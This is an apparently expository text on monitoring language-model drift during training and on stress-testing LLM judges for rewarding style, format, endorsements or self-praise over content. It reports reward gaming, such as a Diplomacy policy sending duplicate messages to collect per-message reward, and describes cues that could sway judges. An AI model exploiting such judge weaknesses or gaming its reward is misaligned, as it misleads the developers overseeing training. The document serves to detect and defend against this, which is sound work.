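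Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, so a high count isn't a fault in itself. They recommend comparing a model's text with other text written for a similar purpose and audience. Reassurance, for example, may suit a reply to someone describing a bereavement but not a reply about a spreadsheet. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so developers generally have to build their own baselines.

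For a feature that takes many values, such as length, the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions instead of averages. For every length, it computes the share of answers in each sample that are that long or shorter, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the old answers but only 28% of the new ones have at most 150 words, the gap at 150 words is 12 percentage points. The test can therefore detect a growing split between short and long answers even when the average length stays the same.

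*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to simple features of generated text, including word categories, sentiment and range of vocabulary. These features were enough to tell language models apart. But the comparison included models as different as OpenAI's small text-ada-001 and the much later GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and neighbouring checkpoints of a single policy differ much less.

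### How many responses a rare word takes

Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of one release's responses and 0.275% of the next release's, a rise of 175%. The number of responses a developer needs from each release is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ depends on how often the developer will accept a false alarm when nothing has changed, and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of z₂ depends on how often the test should catch a real change of this size, and is 0.84 for 80%. The formula gives about 9,600 responses per release. In samples of that size, the word would appear about 10 times in the old release and 26 times in the new one.

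This assumes the developer already suspects the word. Testing 10,000 features at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which sets the threshold for each feature at 0.0005%. That raises z₁ to about 4.56 and the sample to about 36,000 responses per release, less than four times the number needed to test one feature.

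Both figures assume the responses are independent. Several answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so ten answers to each of 960 prompts carry less information than single answers to 9,600 prompts. Kaplan accounts for this by repeatedly drawing random sets of prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together, and measuring how much the result varies between draws.

Small samples can also reverse a conclusion. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, mentions an evaluation on 36 samples whose ordering changed when the sample grew to 500. A finding of "no change" should include how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan's test of 30 questions, each in six wordings, could reliably detect shifts as small as about 3 points in the model with reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, or on a different model, the smallest shift it could detect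 was roughly 6.5 to 11 points.

### What KL divergence misses

Many training runs already calculate the KL divergence from the starting model as part of the objective, which makes it a cheap drift monitor. For a given prompt it is

KL(policy, starting model) = Σ P(y) × log[P(y) ÷ Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, P(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, and Q(y) is the starting model's. The result is zero only if the two models have identical probabilities. Nobody can list every possible response, so in practice developers sample responses from the policy and average log P(y) − log Q(y). If the policy gives a response probability e⁻⁴⁰ and the starting model gives it e⁻⁴⁶, that response contributes 6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

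Because this is an average over everything the policy might write, a rare change hardly affects it. Take the word that rises from 0.1% to 0.275% of responses, and suppose nothing else about the responses changes. Only the split between responses with and without the word then matters:

0.00275 × log(0.00275 ÷ 0.001) + 0.99725 × log(0.99725 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats per response

In a real run, many other things change too. If log P(y) − log Q(y) varies by about 3 nats between responses, its average over 1,000 responses has a sampling error of about 0.1 nats, about 90 times the word's contribution.

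A trivial change can raise KL divergence much more. Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", while the policy opens 99% of them with "Certainly". That adds about 0.64 nats, roughly 600 times as much as the rare word. KL divergence is therefore useful for noticing a sudden, broad change in a training run, but it can stay steady while the model picks up a new habit, or be high when nothing is wrong.

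Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give another reason to expect large values without gaming. They define language drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's language. They prove that when training rewards only the correct final answer, nothing limits how far the model's written reasoning can drift, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of examples does limit it. The proof does not show how much drift usually happens. They also found evidence that runs with the same starting model and data develop different linguistic habits, so a list of features based on one run may miss habits that develop in the next.

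Outsiders usually can't calculate KL divergence because they can't see a model's full set of probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned probabilities for 5 to 20 candidate tokens. The paper uses these probabilities to test whether a service's output distribution has changed between two dates. This test can detect a change, but it can't determine whether new training or new hardware caused it.

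### Comparing with a fixed baseline

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can miss slow drift, as the customer-service example showed, and the problem is far worse with a rare word. Suppose a word that starts in 0.1% of responses becomes 3% more common at every checkpoint. After one checkpoint its rate is 0.103%, so the expected count in 9,600 responses rises from 9.6 to 9.9. Detecting that difference would take about 18 million responses from each checkpoint. But the increases compound, and after about 34 checkpoints the word is 175% more common than at the start. By then, 9,600 responses each from the first and latest checkpoints are enough to detect the change.

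The baseline therefore has to stay fixed, usually at the starting model or the last trusted release. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints still helps show when a sudden change happened.

Even with a fixed baseline, testing each checkpoint separately wastes information, because several slightly high counts in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up:

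Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the count at checkpoint t, μ is the count expected from the baseline, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from building up. The running total S starts at zero and never falls below it, so earlier low counts can't cancel out a later rise. When S passes a chosen threshold, the developer investigates.

In the earlier customer-service example, 5% of the model's answers initially end with a list of "key takeaways", so the developer expects 10 in every sample of 200, with a standard deviation of about 3. The developer sets the allowance at 1.5 and the threshold at 15. The counts below are invented.

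| Checkpoint | Answers with a closing list | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 14 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 15 | 17.5 |

The highest count, 16, is within two standard deviations of 10, so no checkpoint looks unusual on its own. But the running total passes the threshold at the seventh checkpoint.

If the noise followed a bell curve, a chart with these settings would give a false alarm roughly once in 700 checkpoints. A developer with 10,000 such charts would then average more than ten false alarms per checkpoint, so monitoring that many charts requires a higher threshold.

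The chart also accumulates any error in the baseline. If the starting model's true rate is 6% but the developer estimated 5%, every checkpoint adds a false excess of two answers, which is more than the allowance. If the answers were independent, having the starting model answer each of the same 200 prompts 25 times would reduce the baseline's sampling error from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

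### Searching for features nobody listed

A developer who doesn't know what to count can check whether the two sets of answers differ. In a classifier two-sample test, the developer labels each answer with the checkpoint that produced it, trains a simple classifier to predict the label from answers to some of the prompts, then tests it on answers to the rest. If the two sets don't differ, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 2,000 held-out answers, split evenly between the checkpoints, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so 53% accuracy is good evidence of a difference. The features that the classifier relies on most suggest what to examine.

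Much like KL divergence, this test is insensitive to changes in rare words. If the only difference is that one word rises from 0.1% to 0.275% of responses, the best possible classifier is right 50.09% of the time. Confirming that this is better than guessing would take more than two million held-out responses. Counting every word separately is far more sensitive to such a change.

Other methods describe the difference in words. In the simplest, the developer gives a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each version, has it list the differences, and then summarizes or groups the lists. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to something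 a person can name, such as an apology or a question to the user.

In their method, a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every answer, so the developer doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote them. The autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features appear in each answer. The researchers subtract each feature's frequency in one set of answers from its frequency in the other, write better labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, and have a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checks every answer for each proposed trait.

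On 1,000 chat prompts, the method found that xAI's Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than other leading models and clarified ambiguities 20 points more often. On average, it found larger differences than approaches that used only a language model, which cost two to eight times as much. This comparison isn't entirely neutral, since a language model also decided which differences were real. The method also traced gradual trends across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, such as a growing tendency to discuss trade-offs.

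A search that ranks features by difference in frequency will find common habits before rare ones. If a word goes from appearing in 0.1% of answers to 0.275%, the difference is 0.175 percentage points, so the word would be unlikely to reach the top 200. In sets of 1,000 answers, it would appear about once in the old set and three times in the new. Finding it would take a larger sample and a ranking based on relative change or statistical significance.

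Jiang and colleagues also used the method on a sample of the data used to train Tulu-3, an open model, and found that responses to mathematical prompts often contained "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and also used it in answers to some coding questions, particularly those that had several parts and featured a character.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a reinforcement-learning run in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. They looked for features that became more or less common during training, grouped similar ones, and turned them into hypotheses about how the policy had changed. To test a hypothesis, they showed three language models one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and measured whether knowing the hypothesis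 helped the models tell which came first.

| Source of the hypotheses | Hypotheses that helped | Experts' helpfulness rating, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of autoencoder features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 |
| Single autoencoder features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 |
| Language-model summaries of games | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 |

The experts rated the summaries highest even though few of the summaries passed the test. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which put the summaries at a disadvantage because they often described strategy over a whole game. In a separate study with 32 people, some hypotheses from the autoencoder raised accuracy by up to 52 points, while others lowered it. A plausible description of drift therefore still needs checking, which the developer can do by counting how often the trait appears in fresh answers.

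The search uncovered reward gaming. The policy earned 0.02 points for each message it sent to other players during movement phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both patterns. A developer who monitored only the rewarded action would have missed the duplicate diary entries, so it makes sense to also count a suspect feature where the reward doesn't apply.

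Yan and colleagues also compared this run with one that failed to improve. From the sixth batch of training, three batches before the rewards diverged, a classifier using 20 autoencoder features distinguished the two runs fairly well. Most of the signal came from a feature for correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the model in the failing run never learned. The comparison shows that text can change before the reward does, but with only one run of each kind, it can't establish how often such a change would be a correct warning.

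### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after launching GPT‑5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for a check of verbal tics to include those words. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. The article gives no absolute rates, and because the figures came from real traffic, part of the rise could reflect a change in what users were asking.

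The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT‑5.4 a few months later. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. This narrowed the search but did not identify the cause, because the prompt encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions that invite it.

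OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the reward scores of reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs containing those words.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that the creatures happened to appear in tasks with higher scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the word. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it compared or how large the differences were. If there were 21, then 76.2% means 16, and chance would produce 16 or more about 1% of the time. With 210 datasets, chance would be practically ruled out.

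The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned creatures without it. OpenAI found that these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training in both conditions, and concluded that the habit had probably transferred from one to the other. That inference is reasonable, but something else in training could also have raised both rates.

Figures from OpenAI's charts suggest that the spread was less even in actual use. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default, and fell in Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two releases, not checkpoints within one training run, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account. They do show that a widespread habit can still vary greatly between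 settings.

Later experiments confirm that this kind of transfer can happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some more distinctive prompts mostly did not. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, habits tended to spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt was close to its state under the default prompt.

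Habits that a model learned under a "playful" prompt spread more widely when the researchers had first trained it to respond to that prompt as it would by default, which is evidence of cause and effect. However, these models learned about goblins from written examples rather than from a reward, so the experiments don't establish what happened in OpenAI's training.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some playful outputs mention goblins, and later training uses those outputs as examples to imitate, making the word more common. A search of GPT‑5.5's supervised training data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings show that the loop was possible, but not how much it contributed to the words' spread.

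OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the account, but it tested the effect of the prompt rather than the reward. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count goblin mentions in both. OpenAI reports no such test. It both removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, so a later decline would not show which change caused it.

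GPT‑5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT‑5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed the mentions as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the published prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

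OpenAI had more than enough responses to detect a 175% rise in the use of "goblin", but it checked for the word only after people had noticed it by chance. Routinely comparing the frequency of every word against a fixed baseline, either GPT‑5 or an earlier release, could have flagged the change in November. Someone would still have had to decide that a harmless-looking word was worth tracing to its source.

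### Why a tic is easier to find than a shift in tone

The word "goblin" was unusually easy to track. A program can count it without interpreting the sentence, and it was rare enough at first that a modest number of extra uses stood out. Investigators could also search the training data for the exact word and separate outputs that contained it from those that didn't.

A change in tone is usually spread over many expressions, each of which changes only a little. Suppose a policy's tone becomes more confident, and it uses each of 50 hedging phrases 10% less often. If each phrase starts out in 0.5% of responses, detecting the fall in any one of them would take about 300,000 responses per checkpoint. If no response contains more than one of the phrases, the share of responses containing any of them falls from 25% to 22.5%, and detecting that takes only about 4,500 responses per checkpoint. But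 the developer has to know which phrases to group together before counting them.

A model's arguments may change without affecting any feature that can be counted. For example, a policy could stop mentioning the strongest objection to its own conclusion while its answers keep the same length, layout and number of hedges. Flattery is similarly hard to detect by counting. Wu and colleagues point out that phrase counts measure surface language, whereas recognizing flattery requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. For open-ended answers, a person or a judge model has to make that comparison.

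## Testing whether the judge rewards wording or content

Counting features can show that a policy's writing changed, but not whether the change raised its score. A developer can find that out by making controlled edits to answers and having the judge grade them again. A sound judge gives the same score when an edit changes only the wording, and a different score when an edit changes the content but keeps the wording almost the same.

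Suppose a judge scores answers for accuracy on the earlier question about a bridge that opened in 1933. Replacing the sentence "The bridge opened in 1933" with a bold heading, "Opening year", followed by the number should not affect the score, but changing 1933 to 1931 should lower it. Both checks are necessary because a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 would pass the first and fail the second.

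Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on what the judge is grading. Making a reply more formal should not change its grade for accuracy, but could reasonably change its grade for friendliness. It therefore helps to write down the expected result before running the test. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, specifies how each type of edit should change the verdict, which kinds of text it applies to and which checks it must pass.

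### The swap test

Suppose a policy's average score rises from 6.0 to 7.5 between two checkpoints, while its answers gain headings and a more confident tone. The developer has a language model rewrite each old answer in the new style and each new answer in the old style, without adding or removing any claim. The judge then grades all four versions. The scores below are invented.

| | Old style | New style |
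|---|---|---|
| Old content | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| New content | 6.3 | 7.5 |

The new style adds 1.2 points to either content, and the new content adds 0.3 points in either style. Style therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5-point gain, or 80%. The swap test changes style or content while holding the other fixed. Some leaderboards instead adjust for style statistically, which requires inferring its effect from answers that differ in both.

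The two effects don't always add up so neatly. If the new content in the old style scored 6.9 instead of 6.3, the new style would add 1.2 points to the old content but only 0.6 to the new. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

interaction = 7.5 − 7.2 − 6.9 + 6.0 = −0.6

On average, style would now add 0.9 points and content 0.6. The interaction can be negative when scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise, and positive when a layout helps only if there is enough material to lay out. In either case, the developer should report both style effects as well as their average, because there is no single correct way to split the gain between style and content.

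An interaction can also come from the rewriting itself, because the two mixed versions went through a rewriting model and the two originals did not. Suppose rewriting adds 0.4 points whatever the style, perhaps because the model tidies the grammar. In the original example, the old content in the new style would score 7.6, and the new content in the old style would score 6.7. A developer who made only the first of these versions would credit style with 1.6 points of a 1.5-point gain. With both versions, the style effect is 1.6 points for the old content and 0.8 for the new, and the average is still 1.2. The extra 0.4 points cancel out of the averages but produce an interaction of −0.8. To check for this, the developer can have the model reword the old answers in their own style. If those score 6.4 instead of 6.0, the rewriting is responsible.

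The same arithmetic can separate the effects of features outside the text, such as order and labels. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three judges that return a choice and a probability without any explanation. They gave each judge 1,500 pairs of summaries and swapped the order and the A/B labels separately. Cloudflare's Clef Flash showed no preference for either position, but it gave a summary 8.2 percentage points more probability when the summary was labelled B. On pairs of short humorous texts, it favoured the label A by 8.6 points. The usual check, which reverses the order and relabels the answers to match, would have mixed the two effects.

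Detecting small effects requires a fair number of prompts. If the content effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 prompts give a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The 0.3-point content effect would be only just distinguishable from zero, while the style effect would be clear.

After the swap test, the developer still has to judge whether each effect reflects quality. Headings may help readers, in which case some of the 1.2 points are deserved. The 0.3 points for content may be undeserved. When a later checkpoint claims that the city's engineering records confirm the wrong year, a faithful rewrite has to keep that claim, so any credit the judge gives for the invented records appears as a content effect. The developer needs to fact-check the answers to find such claims.

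### Checking that a rewrite kept the content

A model asked to reword a text can change its content by accident. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found this while testing whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They asked a model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, and it added phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice". Each of these filler-like phrases asserts something that the evidence did not state. In 31 of a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most of the human annotators judged that the claim had changed.

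Three rewrites of the model's instructions failed to fix the problem, but a program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced the count to 5 of 46. The annotators still disagreed. One thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim and marked 32 of the 46 sentences as changed, while the other two almost never did. The researchers dropped both length-changing edits from the results.

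Their full procedure is worth copying. One language model writes the edits, and a model from a different family checks that the facts and the other features of the sentence stayed the same. Three people then compare the two sentences without knowing which is the edit, and say only whether the second claims more than the evidence supports. Since wording can sway people too, a narrow question and hidden labels are safer than asking which sentence is better. Judges from still other model families grade the pairs only after these checks, which 96 of the 190 edits meant to be neutral passed, along with 246 of the 288 meant to change the claim.

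Developers with less time can review a sample. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), researchers had GPT-4-Turbo damage answers in specified ways, read a quarter of the results in each category, and refined the instructions until they were satisfied. If a reviewer reads 100 rewrites and finds no changed content, the true rate of changed content could still be as high as about 3%.

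### Steady judges that miss changes in meaning

Chen and colleagues summarize a judge with two numbers:

invariance = share of neutral edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of content edits after which the verdict changes

A perfect judge would score 100% on both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that gives every answer a 7 would have 100% invariance and no sensitivity, so neither number is informative alone. The two also trade off, because a judge that reacts to tiny differences in its own grades will catch more real changes but raise more false alarms. The researchers therefore had every judge return a graded score and chose a cut-off at which its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the neutral edits.

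The content edits overstated claims in two ways. Some widened a claim's scope, so that "The drug may lower blood pressure in adults over 60" might become "The drug may lower blood pressure in adults". Others made the claim more certain, as in "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults over 60".

| Judge | Unchanged after neutral edits | Changed after wider scope | Changed after stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
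| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 97.9% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Average | 94.5% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the content edits. DeepSeek V4 Flash reacted to 14.0% of the strengthened claims and 9.4% of the neutral edits, so it barely distinguished the two. The judges detected the removal of a hedge least often, at an average rate of 21.0%.

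When a policy drifts towards a confident tone and stops writing "may" and "in some patients", it makes stronger claims than its evidence allows. A judge that misses four out of five such changes will rarely mark it down. The experiment does not show that these judges reward confidence, but if confidence raises the score even slightly elsewhere in the grading, little would counteract the drift.

The seven judges are small or inexpensive models. Frontier models may do better, but developers are likely to use inexpensive ones when a training run needs a million gradings. The high invariance figure of 94.5% also does not show how a judge reacts to padding, because the researchers had dropped the length-changing edits and the remaining neutral edits changed only format, formality and word order. The test also covers only one quality, whether a claim goes beyond its evidence.

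Chen and colleagues present measuring sensitivity as new, but *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* had already tested judges with edits meant to lower the score and edits meant to leave it unchanged. Chen and colleagues add human confirmation of every edit's effect and a comparison of judges at similar levels of invariance. They also claim in their abstract that pressing a model to be accurate makes it narrow its claims while stating them more strongly, but they did not test this.

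### What agreement with human labels can hide

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. Chen and colleagues tested how much agreement is possible without reading the content. They built simple predictors that used features such as length, punctuation and formatting to predict which of two answers was marked as preferred in a public label set. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

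On MT-Bench, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, these predictors agreed with the votes on 67.4% of pairs. A judge that agrees on 75% scores less than 8 points higher than a program that can't tell a true statement from a false one. On RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two standard tests of reward models, the predictors reached 62.4%.

RewardBench's designers required the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one, so that favoring longer answers would not help a judge. But as a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench came closest to chance, at 54.7%. Its answers to each prompt are written at three levels of stylistic elaboration and compared in every combination of levels, so style varies independently of which answer is better.

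These results show that a judge could agree fairly often with people while ignoring content, but not that any particular judge does so. The researchers planned to measure how much such label sets overstate a judge's accuracy, but have not yet done it. The MT-Bench figure could also arise because longer answers are sometimes better and voters preferred them for that reason. A developer can learn more by reporting the surface-only predictor's agreement next to the judge's and by also running content edits.

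### Peer reviews in other words

A larger study, *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), tested only neutral edits. It used 674 human-written reviews for two machine-learning conferences, along with 4,044 rewrites by language models that kept each review's judgements and arguments. GPT-5-mini judged them on 29 measures of review quality from four earlier projects. The study left out measures of clarity and presentation, which rewriting ought to affect.

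Each measure underwent two tests. The first checked for a systematic shift in scores after rewriting. The second checked for positive evidence that the average shift was negligible, meaning smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the score differences. The second test was needed because the first could miss a shift. Scores shifted systematically on 23 measures, and the other six passed the test for negligible change. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 measures received the same classification.

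The rewrites scored higher on some measures and lower on others. On one project's five-point scale for comprehensiveness, they gained 0.38 points. On another project's ten-point scale for analytical depth, which compares each review with a human-written one, they lost 1.19 points. Because the size and direction of the bias depend on the question put to the judge, a developer can't correct for style by subtracting a fixed amount from every polished answer's score.

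Some of the 23 shifts are too small to matter. A measure of relevance moved by only 0.012 on a five-point scale, but it failed the second test because its scores hardly varied, which made the allowed shift tiny. A noisier measure is allowed a larger shift, so it can pass more easily. For checking a training gain, it is better to compare the shift with the gain. A shift of 0.05 points matters much more if the policy gained 0.1 points than if it gained a full point.

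Accidental changes of content can't explain the largest shifts. When annotators checked 50 pairs, they answered 94% of the time that the original and the rewrite would give an author essentially the same feedback. If the other 6% of rewrites accounted for the whole rise in comprehensiveness, each would have had to gain more than six points on a five-point scale. But changes of content could easily account for the shift in relevance. Even a faithful rewrite may also make a vague criticism easier to follow.

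All the broad ratings, such as overall quality and overall depth, shifted. The six stable measures covered more specific things, such as how many actionable insights a review contained or whether it included criticism. This suggests asking the judge narrower questions, although some specific measures, including those for praise and examples, also shifted. The study did not damage the content of any review, so it is not known whether the six stable measures would detect a worse one.

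### Repeating the test during training

A judge that passes these tests before training may still reward style later, when the policy produces text unlike the text they used. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes comparing the judge's response to format changes with its response to damaged content as training proceeds. If format comes to matter more and content less, the policy may be gaming the judge.

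Suppose the developer samples answers at each checkpoint and makes two edited versions of each answer, one with the headings removed and one with an important fact deleted. The numbers below are invented.

| Training step | Score lost without headings | Score lost without the fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 600 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.83 |

At the start, the judge's scores depended mostly on the fact. By step 600, the headings were worth nearly twice as much. The judge was the same model throughout, so the change must have come from the answers.

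Such a change can also occur without reward gaming. Later answers may contain more headings, so stripping the headings alters them more. They may also state each fact twice or include more facts, so deleting one does less harm. Counting headings and facts at every checkpoint helps distinguish these cases. The developer should look at both losses as well as their ratio, because the ratio becomes very large and unstable when the loss from damaged content is close to zero.

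Format can also affect how large a training gain appears. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model, which never saw the X-ray, read the checklist and decided whether it supported a sentence from a radiology report. The first model earned a reward when that decision was correct. During training, a program standardized each checklist before the second model read it, listing the findings in a fixed order and marking every unmentioned finding as absent.

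After training, the researchers had several checkers read the same saved checklists both as written and in the training format. They scored how well each checker distinguished supported from unsupported sentences by adding the share of supported sentences it accepted to the share of unsupported sentences it rejected, then subtracting 100%, so that guessing scores zero. The table shows how many percentage points this score rose from the untrained model to the trained ones.

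| Checker | Gain with checklists as written | Gain in the training format |
|---|---|---|
| The model that supplied the reward | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| MedGemma, a medical model not used in training | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| A fixed rule that uses no language model | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The training format increased the gain measured by the model that supplied the reward and decreased the gain measured by MedGemma. The two changes differed by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). Neither change was statistically clear on its own, but the difference between them reappeared, at 7.7 points, in patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

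The format changed content as well as form, as Vosoughi and colleagues point out, because entering a finding as absent adds a statement that the model did not make. They tested the two parts of the format separately and found that the added absences accounted for 4.6 points of the difference. The fixed order accounted for the other 1.6, which could be chance. The checking models evidently differed in how they treated findings that a checklist did not mention. When a sentence correctly said that such a finding was absent, one model accepted the sentence 1% of the time and another 97%.

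The results don't suggest that the policy was gaming its reward. The fixed rule and MedGemma both recorded gains with the checklists as written, and these were larger on the unseen patients, at 12.6 and 11.8 points. All these figures rest on labels that a program extracted from existing reports and that radiologists did not review. The experiment does show that one checker can measure the same improvement as twice as large as another does because of how a program laid out the text. Anyone comparing two checkpoints should put both sets of answers in the same format, and try more than one format before reporting the gain.

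### Endorsements, authority and self-praise

Some cues can affect an answer's credibility without changing its content. Agrawal and Mamidi measured the effect of two of them. They told the judges that 80% of earlier readers preferred one text and 20% the other, then reversed the figures. In a separate test, they labelled one text as written by a person and the other as written by AI, then swapped the labels. They made up both the figures and the labels, and instructed the judges to consider only the texts. The table shows how many percentage points of probability a text gained with the favourable figure or label rather than the unfavourable one.

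| Cue and task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader preference, humour | 13.5 | 4.8 | 27.8 |
| Reader preference, helpfulness | 13.7 | 4.4 | 19.1 |
| Human rather than AI author, humour | 7.0 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Human rather than AI author, helpfulness | 3.4 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Human rather than AI author, summaries | 13.7 | 32.1 | 7.0 |

Reversing the reader figures changed which humorous text Perplexity Decider chose in 40.4% of pairs, while repeating the same request changed its choice in at most 0.08%. A judge can therefore be almost perfectly consistent across repeated requests and still be easy to sway. The reader figures affected Clef Flash less than the other two judges, but it was by far the most sensitive to authorship when judging summaries.

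The cues in this experiment appeared beside the texts, where a policy could not have put them, so these figures don't show how much a policy could raise its score by writing "most experts agree" into its answer. Some evidence suggests that such wording can help. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) cites a study by Hwang and colleagues in which persuasive cues, including claims of majority support, raised judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions. In the paper's own experiment, six judges rated the same answers with and without a set of invented opinions attributed to six named people. The opinions changed the ratings in opposite directions for different judges, so a result for one judge can't be assumed to hold for another.

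Neither experiment tested self-praise or flattery, which a policy can easily learn to write. A developer can test whether the judge rewards them by adding a sentence such as "I have checked every step carefully" to a set of correct solutions and a set of wrong ones. A neutral sentence of the same length serves as a control, since the judge might reward any added text. In this invented example, the scores are out of 10.

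| | No addition | Neutral sentence | Self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Wrong solutions | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

Compared with the neutral sentence, self-praise raises the judge's score by 0.1 points for correct solutions and 1.1 for wrong ones. If the test set were half correct and half wrong, the average effect would be 0.6 points, which would hide that nearly all of the gain goes to wrong solutions. Self-praise also shrinks the gap between correct and wrong solutions from 4.0 points to 3.0, which weakens the training signal in favour of correct ones.

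Judges may be easier to sway when they don't know the answer themselves. Guerra and colleagues found that judges rated known-correct answers 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they were given the correct answer. The researchers did not test whether giving judges the answer also makes them harder to persuade. A developer can check this by running the self-praise test twice, once with the correct solution in the judge's instructions and once without.

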